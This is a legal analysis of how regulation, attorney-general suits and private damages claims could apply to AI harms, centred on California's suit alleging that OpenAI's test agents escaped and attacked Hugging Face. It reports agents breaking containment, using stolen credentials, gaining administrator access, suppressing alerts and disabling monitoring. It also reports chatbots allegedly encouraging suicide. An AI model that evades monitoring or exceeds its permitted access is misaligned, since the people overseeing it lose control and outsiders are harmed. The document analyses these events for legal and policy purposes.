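A group of senators has been negotiating a bill that would give the government broader powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to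 Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had not published any text by mid-September.

The negotiators are Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican commerce committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar wants any deal to require developers to work with government experts who verify and test their models. Cruz has described the aim more narrowly, as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. The draft would also override state AI laws, so some of its supporters mainly want stronger safety rules, while others mainly want fewer state rules.

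Opponents think regulation will slow American companies down in competition with China. President Trump called existential risk from AI a "hoax" in September, and the administration's *AI Action Plan* begins by attacking "red tape and onerous regulation". State legislatures have also been wary. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly supported slowing the pace of development, but this does not mean they would support giving an official the power to veto their next product.

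The agents in the July attack escaped during testing, so a power to block releases would not have prevented it. The proposed duty to prevent catastrophic risks could help with internal tests, but only if it applies during development. Giving the commerce secretary power to order corrections to a test would address the problem more directly than a power to block releases.

### Knowledge, capture and delay

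The usual objection to regulators is that they know less than the companies they supervise, and this plainly applies to AI. The EU's response is to give officials access to everything that employees can see. Access helps only if officials have the skills and time to use it, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and expertise. A regulator can also ask the developer to design its own containment and prove that it works, because officials need less knowledge to check a proof than to write one.

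Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to supervise, is harder to fix. It can result from lobbying, the hope of future jobs or dependence on companies for information. AI regulators are at particular risk because few people understand frontier models and most of them work for a handful of companies. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to sue when it fails to act. The EU has moved slightly in this direction. Its scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk, and a business that builds on another provider's model can file a complaint and comment before the Commission closes the case. CCIA Europe opposed that right to comment. Leaving attorneys general and victims free to sue also helps, because a company would then have to win over several institutions instead of one.

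A slow regulator can act too late or hold up something useful. The Commission was still reading answers almost five months after the July attack, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months, though fast by the standards of European competition law. A power to approve releases could also hold up useful models, because an official gets blamed for a disaster caused by a model he let through, while hardly anyone notices the software flaws that a blocked model would have found. Congress could limit this danger by covering only the most capable models and by letting a release go ahead unless the government objects within, say, 60 days. That period would have to start only once the developer had handed over everything the government asked for, or a developer could use up the time by answering slowly.

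## Attorney general lawsuits under consumer protection and nuisance law

American officials could not order OpenAI to stop its tests, but they could sue it under laws that long predate AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which covers dishonest and unfair business practices. The defendants in *People v. OpenAI* are the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and its controlling non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation.

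### What California alleges

The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI gave assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI actually broke its own policies and kept testing after seeing evidence that its security could not contain the models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies one of those policies as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks, which calls for continuous monitoring.

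California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Ignoring a warning is close to recklessness, while missing one may be ordinary carelessness. According to OpenAI, staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June and let the tests continue, which falls somewhere between the two. California does not have to show which one happened, because the Unfair Competition Law does not require proof of intent.

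The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It describes attacks on a foreign government's health databases and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. The 80-plus incidents may not all have been attacks like July's. Without a list of them, outsiders cannot tell how many reached other people's computers and how many were agents misusing a tool inside the company.

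California argues in its complaint that the danger continues. It cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On 25 September, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models, and according to the complaint the pause ended on 1 October.

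Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, since it can now question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to punish the company for withholding evidence.

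OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes a spokesperson who says that since July the company has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also says it has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. Both sides could be partly right about the subpoenas, because a company can publish a great deal about one incident and still refuse to hand over records of the others.

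California is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also wants OpenAI to repay the money people lost through its practices and give up the profits it made from those practices. The profits will be hard to measure because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never sold.

### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

The Unfair Competition Law dates to 1933. It forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state wins if it proves any one of the three.

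The Unfair Competition Law treats a practice as unlawful if it breaks some other law, in effect borrowing that law and adding its own remedies. *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists creating a public nuisance among the grounds for the claim (Vinyas, 2026). Bonta might have based the claim on an anti-hacking statute instead, but would then have had to show that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were breaking in.

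A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on the false statement or lost money because of it. OpenAI will probably argue that a general statement about taking safety seriously makes no specific promise. Courts often accept that defence for slogans, but a statement that the company constantly monitors its tests is specific enough to be false.

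According to Vinyas, California also counts the agents' own deceptions, such as their use of stolen credentials, as fraudulent acts by OpenAI. This argument seems weaker because the agents deceived login systems, while the legal test is whether a practice would deceive people.

Unfairness is the vaguest of the three. California courts have used several tests for it in consumer cases, including weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness and checking whether it offends a policy in existing legislation. The state says it was unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. OpenAI can reply that testing hacking ability helps defenders, and that a test with every safeguard on would not have measured that ability. But this justifies only switching off the model's safeguards, and doesn't explain why the monitoring of the models' reasoning left these tests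 out.

### SB 53 and the promises of 2025

The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, which is also missing from Vinyas's list of the legal grounds. So the state does not seem to be relying on a violation of SB 53 as the unlawful act, even though the alleged failure to follow the Preparedness Framework resembles a breach that SB 53 penalises. Bonta has not explained the choice. One possible reason is that SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, so the state would have had to argue about whether promises concerning these tests fell within it. The state could still ask the court for permission to add the claim.

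OpenAI might use SB 53 as a defence, arguing that the legislature has already decided what frontier developers must do. The California Supreme Court addressed this kind of argument in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). Nobody can challenge a practice as unfair if a statute expressly permits it, but a practice is not lawful just because one statute doesn't forbid it. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, but this does not mean that SB 53 permitted the tests.

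Bonta had also obtained safety promises from OpenAI a year earlier, when the company needed his consent to restructure. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Citing Politico, Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

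Neither of the two legal claims depends on that agreement. It could still help the state as evidence that OpenAI knew the attorney general was concerned about safety, since the company promised him it would put safety first. If OpenAI broke a specific term, such as the committee's duty to review each model, the state could presumably sue over the breach separately. The general promise to prioritise safety is much harder to enforce, because OpenAI can always claim to have kept it.

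### How counting decides the penalty

A single $2,500 penalty is trivial for OpenAI, so the financial effect depends on how many violations the court finds. The best guide is *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, in which California sued over the marketing of pelvic mesh, an implant that caused some women chronic pain and other lasting injuries. The state argued that the company's brochures, instructions and sales talks downplayed the risks.

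In 2020, after a trial without a jury, the judge counted 275,195 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a separate law on false advertising. Each deceptive communication counted as a separate violation, so one misleading brochure produced thousands of violations as the company handed out copies. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

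The Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment in 2022 but cut it to about $302 million, or 241,630 violations at the same rate. It approved counting violations by the number of communications, but removed the penalties for conversations with doctors because the state had not proved what the sales representatives said in them. California's Supreme Court and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal.

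The possible totals against OpenAI vary just as widely. The figures below use the maximum penalty against both defendants, $5,000 per violation. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which 100,000 Californians read a misleading statement.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
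| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person who read a misleading statement | 100,000 | $500 million |

California therefore has a financial reason to focus on OpenAI's statements. They are in writing, which avoids the problem with the sales conversations, and the company's web records might show how many people opened each page. Courts have some precedent for counting readers. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false claims, not the claims themselves.

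The judge must also consider how serious and persistent the conduct was, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant is worth. A judge who thought that few readers had cared about OpenAI's testing methods could set a penalty of a few dollars per violation. But the number of violations is a poor measure of danger. An unmonitored test that nearly shut down a hospital might count as one violation, while a misleading web page about the same test could count as 100,000. The cheapest way for a company to reduce its exposure to penalties for misleading statements is to publish less about its tests.

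### What the state must show for a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant created or helped create it. A typical example is a factory that fills a neighbourhood with fumes.

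If the state proves a nuisance, the judge can order the defendant to abate it, which means removing the danger. A factory might have to install filters. OpenAI might have to use isolated test machines, monitor every test and halt testing whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission. Abatement is meant to prevent future harm, so it does not compensate people for harm they have already suffered.

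The hard part for California is showing that a considerable number of people are affected now. The known victims of July's attack were a few organisations. California argues in its complaint that a future loss of control could endanger any service that relies on a computer or the internet. That may be true, but judges are more cautious about ordering a company to remove a danger that has not yet reached most of the public. The record of more than 80 losses of control could persuade a judge that another escape is likely.

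### Lead paint and opioids

States and cities have tried to use nuisance law against whole industries, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case brought by ten California cities and counties, the state's Court of Appeal held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it could poison children. Selling a product that later proved harmful would not have been enough to make them liable.

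The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. The appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951. In 2019, the companies settled for $305 million, 19 years after the case began.

Oklahoma tried the same theory against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. A trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million for one year of treatment and prevention programmes, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of lawful products. The court reasoned that the company had no control over the pills once it had sold them, that the harm was to individual patients rather than to a right shared by the public, and that a manufacturer could otherwise remain liable forever.

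| | Lead paint in California | Opioids in Oklahoma | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant did | Promoted paint it knew to be dangerous | Marketed a lawful medicine | Ran its own agents |
| Control over the danger at the time of the suit | None | None | Nearly complete |
| Who else contributed | Landlords and other paint makers | Doctors, pharmacies and other drug makers | A software company whose product had a flaw |
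| Harm already done | Lead in a large number of homes | Widespread addiction and death | Break-ins at a few known organisations |
| Result | $305 million settlement | Reversed on appeal | Undecided |

The case against OpenAI resembles the lead paint litigation in that the defendant allegedly knew of the danger. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But as in the opioid litigation, the state is stretching a doctrine that developed around land and asking a judge to set safety rules for a complicated industry. OpenAI can also use the argument about public rights by saying that Hugging Face's servers were private property.

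The Oklahoma court's other objections hardly apply. OpenAI was running the agents itself, no doctor or customer stood between it and the harm, and breaking into servers is illegal. Causation is also much simpler than in the opioid cases, because nobody disputes which agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2021, a California judge rejected nuisance claims against several opioid makers because the plaintiffs had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

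The nuisance claim has a real chance because the San Francisco court is bound by California's precedents, not Oklahoma's. The deception claim still looks safer because it requires only a specific untrue statement. The nuisance claim would be much weaker against a developer that had released a model to the public and lost control of how people used it, a situation closer to selling pills.

### What other states are suing over

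Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The suit makes ten claims, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Four concern deceptive or unfair trade, and the other six cover negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum.

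Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states allege that ChatGPT harms its users, including children, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging suicide. The suits don't deal with agents escaping from tests.

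Sharing lawyers matters because few attorneys general have enough staff to fight a large AI company alone. Kentucky, which has sued over AI chatbots, hired a firm that had led much of the litigation over opioids and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Outside firms make large cases possible for small states, but they often work for a share of the winnings, which gives them more reason to pursue money than changes to a company's testing.

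### The non-profits' suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits (Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable Education Fund and The Alliance for Secure AI) filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the coalition wants to halt further development. One of the lawyers comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had sued OpenAI in September.

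The complaint argues that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent harm. Much of its evidence comes from the companies. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

Such statements are awkward for the defendants, but they are guesses about the future and do not identify an unlawful practice. Using them in court also gives executives a reason to keep their fears to themselves. The complaint opens with four actual incidents: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian health database, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote data. All four involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the plaintiffs will need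 separate evidence against the other three companies.

Private plaintiffs can ask for much less than the attorney general. Under the Unfair Competition Law, only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties, and no one can recover damages. A private plaintiff can get an injunction and restitution, the return of money the defendant took from it. Hugging Face could not use the law to recover its cleanup costs, because that money never went to OpenAI.

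Private plaintiffs must also show standing, a sufficient personal stake in the case. Before 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice.

A non-profit can meet this test even if no agent has hacked it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' organisation had lost money when it diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A group would have a good argument if it spent the summer helping schools or hospitals defend themselves against rogue agents, but a poor one if it only wrote press releases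 about the danger.

Even if the non-profits have standing, they must still win on the merits, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue successfully before a disaster. California judges can refuse relief under this law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy, as an order halting frontier AI development at five companies plainly would. A narrower order, such as one forbidding tests of hacking agents on machines with a path to the internet, would be much easier to defend. If the non-profits won such an order, it would cover companies that Bonta has not sued.

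### Old laws and fair warning

The case for using older laws is that they don't require legislators to predict what will go wrong. SB 53 was about six months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the state's view its reporting rule did not cover the attack. The Unfair Competition Law covered the same events without amendment. It also lets a judge order a defendant to change its conduct, which SB 53's penalty clause does not.

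That flexibility means a developer may learn what the law required only after a judge has ruled. No statute in May 2026 specified how OpenAI should isolate a test or when it should stop one. Judges could also disagree, and a company facing suits from nine or ten states might receive conflicting orders. As with negligence, this uncertainty may lead a developer to spend too much or too little on safety.

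The strength of this objection depends on the claim. A company chooses its public statements and can check whether they are true, so it has little reason to be surprised when a state penalises a false one. Companies also don't need a new statute to know that breaking into other people's servers is illegal. The objection is strongest against the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were unfairly weak for the risk, because nobody can say how strong they had to be until a court rules.

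A judge can reduce the unfairness by keeping penalties low where the standard was unclear and relying on an injunction, which specifies what the company must do from then on. But an injunction binds only the defendant. If only OpenAI has to isolate its tests, its competitors can go on testing more cheaply and less safely. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is therefore a fair objection to the remedy, though a poor defence to the allegations. Only legislation, or a series of similar lawsuits, would hold its competitors to the same standard.

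## Private lawsuits for damages under existing law

Civil penalties go to the state, so a person or company harmed by an AI system usually has to sue to recover losses. American victims rely mainly on negligence and on product liability, the law on harm from defective products. Courts developed both long before AI. The best-known AI cases so far are about chatbots that allegedly harmed their users.

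### A negligence claim, step by step

A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a hacking test, break into a payroll company, corrupt its files and shut it down for four days. The company spends $2 million on repairs and loses $3 million in business, and its clients lose another $10 million.

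Duty should be the easiest step to prove. The payroll company has never dealt with the developer, but negligence law does not usually require a relationship between the two. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a mother sued in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots that imitated fictional characters, died by suicide. The judge applied a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control that risk, owes them a duty of care. The mother alleged that the company had created such a risk by releasing its app to the public. A developer running its own agents has more control over them than a chatbot company has over millions of private conversations.

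To show a breach, the payroll company would compare the cost of better containment with the harm it would have prevented, as in the Hand formula. It would also look for warnings the developer ignored and promises it broke. The developer might answer that every AI company tests its models this way, but common practice is useful evidence, not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have received storm warnings, although most owners did not supply them.

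Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. An agent can escape even with good monitoring, so an escape alone does not prove carelessness, but jurors who have just heard about the damage may think it does.

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant can avoid much of this argument if the developer broke a safety statute meant to prevent the same kind of harm. The state frontier AI laws may not support such a claim, because they mostly address catastrophes and a court could well decide that they were not meant to protect a payroll company from a four-day shutdown.

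The payroll company must then show that the attack would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. A claimant suing over July's attack could point to OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert before the break-in. Courts generally do not let claimants use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, but they often admit a company's own investigation of what went wrong as evidence.

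The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable, but not every detail. A developer that tests whether agents can hack would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, even if the agents escaped through an unknown flaw. The developer would have a better argument if the agents had escaped from a test of essay writing, but each incident that AI companies publish weakens that argument. If the payroll company had neglected basic security, most courts would reduce its damages to reflect its share of the blame.

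### When somebody else misuses the model

Suppose a criminal uses a released model to attack the payroll company. The developer will argue that the criminal's choice was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. But a crime does not have this effect if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its room keys on an open counter can't put all the blame on the thief. A developer that released a model with strong hacking capabilities and no safeguards would be in much the same position. The developer would have a far better defence if the criminal had defeated good safeguards with a new technique.

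Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

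California therapists have had a similar duty since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). They must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. That duty depends on the therapist's close relationship with the patient, and an AI company has no comparable relationship with most of its users. Unlike a gun shop, however, it often has a record of what they typed. If courts held companies responsible only for threats their staff had actually noticed, companies would have a reason to look less carefully. A duty to notice what reasonable monitoring would reveal avoids this problem but would reduce users' privacy.

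Victims may also sue the companies that supplied a developer. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed claims against Google, which had neither made nor distributed the chatbot app. The mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and provided computing services tailored to its maker, while knowing from internal research that the underlying model was dangerous. The judge found these allegations sufficient, at that stage, to treat Google as a component manufacturer and as having aided the wrong. Routine services that anyone can buy would not have been enough. If a small developer cannot pay damages, a claim against a rich supplier may be the only one worth bringing.

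### Losses that are only financial

The payroll company's hardest problem may be the economic loss rule. In most negligence cases, a claimant cannot recover a financial loss unless it results from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. Courts adopted the rule because a single mistake can cause an almost unlimited number of people to lose money.

The California Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A months-long gas leak had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost their customers. The court refused the businesses compensation because they had suffered no injury or property damage, and it saw no fair way to decide which of the many affected businesses should be paid.

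| Loss in the payroll example | Amount | Can the victim recover it in negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll company's repairs | $2 million | Probably, if the court treats corrupted files as damaged property |
| Payroll company's lost business | $3 million | Probably, if it resulted from that damage |
| Losses of the firms whose staff it pays | $10 million | Probably not |

Even if the payroll company wins everything it asks for, the developer pays only a third of the $15 million loss. If the agents had copied files without damaging any, the developer might owe nothing in negligence. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to this second case, because the known harm was exposed data and cleanup costs. Hugging Face could therefore recover little even with good evidence of carelessness.

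The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers cleanup costs, but only if the access was intentional, which is doubtful in OpenAI's case. The older tort of interfering with someone's property has the same difficulty. A hacked company may therefore find that negligence law covers the developer's conduct but not the cleanup costs, and that the Act doesn't help because the developer didn't intend the access.

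### Whether a model is a product

Under product liability law, a claimant can win damages from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The claimant has to prove that the item was a product, that it had a defect and that the defect caused an injury. People who never bought the product can sue too, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes.

American courts mostly think of products as physical objects and have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms they had chosen using a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. Software is harder to classify. The *Garcia* ruling cites a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit a man, who claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The Florida court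 treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

The judge in *Garcia* drew the same distinction. The chatbot app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages or its use of human mannerisms, but not so far as they arose from the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This distinction is hard to draw for a chatbot because its design determines what it says. It is easier to draw for an agent that breaks into a server, because the agent's actions cause harm without anyone having to read or believe anything.

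The developer can still argue that it sells a service, since customers normally use its models over the internet and receive no copy. It has a better argument if it never sold the model. Product liability applies to products that a company has put on the market, so it probably would not cover an experimental model that escaped from an internal test.

### Design defects and warnings

States use two main tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A customer who asks a coding agent to fix a billing program doesn't expect it to break into a payroll company's systems, so the claimant might win on this test. However, California courts use it only where people know from ordinary experience how safe a product should be, and a judge may decide that few people have such expectations about AI agents.

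The other test weighs the risks of the design against its benefits, including whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This greatly helps a claimant who has no access to the model.

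Unlike a cracked brake pipe, the part of a model that made it misbehave usually cannot be identified, so a claimant would do better to argue that the safeguards around the model were inadequate. Training the model to refuse all hacking tasks would make it less useful to people who defend computer systems, and the developer could argue that this loss was too great. Requiring human approval before an agent enters a new network would reduce its usefulness much less, and an expert could show that this safeguard works.

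A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the mother had not claimed to monitor her son's technology or to read warnings routinely. The judge found no legal authority requiring her to claim either, and accepted as sufficient her allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

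Warnings matter less when the victim is a third party. The payroll company, for example, would never see a notice in the agent's user manual. The notice might help the developer shift some of the blame to a customer who read it and still gave the agent unlimited access, but it is a poor substitute for making the agent safer.

### Contracts, open weights and Section 230

Terms of use often limit what a customer can recover, sometimes to the price of a year's subscription. Some also require private arbitration, which keeps the dispute out of court. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. California courts will not enforce a clause that excuses fraud or deliberate harm, and generally will not enforce one that excuses gross negligence. Minors can usually cancel their contracts.

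None of this binds a victim who never agreed to the terms, like the payroll company. A contract can even help a victim. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face might be able to sue for breach of its own terms of service, depending on what they prohibit.

Claims are mostly harder to bring against a developer that releases a model's weights openly, for anyone to download and run. The developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, and will blame whoever removed the safeguards. If the model was free, the developer may also argue that it sold no product. In *Garcia*, the judge said that Google would not become a component supplier merely because someone used technology it had made public.

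But a developer knows before it publishes the weights that people will remove the safeguards and that it cannot take the model back. A claimant could argue that the developer should therefore take more care before release. The argument seems right for a model with dangerous capabilities that other available models lack. For a model no more capable than those already online, the claimant would struggle to show that the release made any difference.

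Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information somebody else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue Facebook over a user's post. The protection does not extend to anyone even partly responsible for creating the information, and a chatbot composes its own answers. A developer can argue that the answer is based on the user's prompt and on text other people wrote, but accepting that argument would stretch the law a long way.

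Section 230 offers even less protection against claims about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The claim concerned the filter itself rather than anything a user had published. Section 230 should protect a developer even less when its agents break into a server, because a break-in is not a form of publishing.

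### Garcia, Raine and the other chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her son Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, but rejected her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that the company's app had caused the death.

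The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. The judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that a defendant cannot automatically appeal this kind of ruling straight away. The criticism has some force because many chatbot conversations look like speech to their readers, but a free speech defence would not help a developer whose agents had stolen passwords.

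The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the app was defective. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

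In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had caused their son's suicide. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and violation of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI answered that Raine had violated its terms by misusing ChatGPT, and relied on Section 230.

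A San Francisco judge has since combined *Raine* with similar cases so that they can share evidence and legal rulings, despite an objection from one claimant's lawyer (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the request to combine the cases, which lists eight of them. Five of the eight concern deaths, and four include claims of negligence per se. There were about a dozen cases at first, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 by December.

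KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes one of the newer claimants, Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died after talking with ChatGPT about philosophy and suffering. The claims now extend beyond suicide. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a ChatGPT schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

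These cases have established less than their number suggests. *Garcia* is an early ruling by one trial judge applying Florida law, and no other court has to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this may give claimants false hope, though it also considers whether lawsuits could destroy the AI industry. *Garcia* does show that a judge can apply ordinary rules about duty, design and warnings to an AI system without new legislation.

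The chatbot cases are much less informative about autonomous or catastrophic harm. In the suicide cases, the main dispute is whether a conversation caused a person's own act, a question that does not arise when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers. A hacking case raises questions that the chatbot cases do not answer, such as whether stolen data counts as damaged property and whether an unreleased model is a product. A victory for the Raine family also would not show that a developer could pay for a disaster that killed thousands. Iowa's lawsuit, one of the state suits from October, comes closer to the July attack because it includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

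### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, and therefore covers AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so people harmed by older products still have to rely on the 1985 rules. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes those rules as a balance between consumers and producers.

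A claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, judges must consider its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after release. A company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand is liable as the manufacturer.

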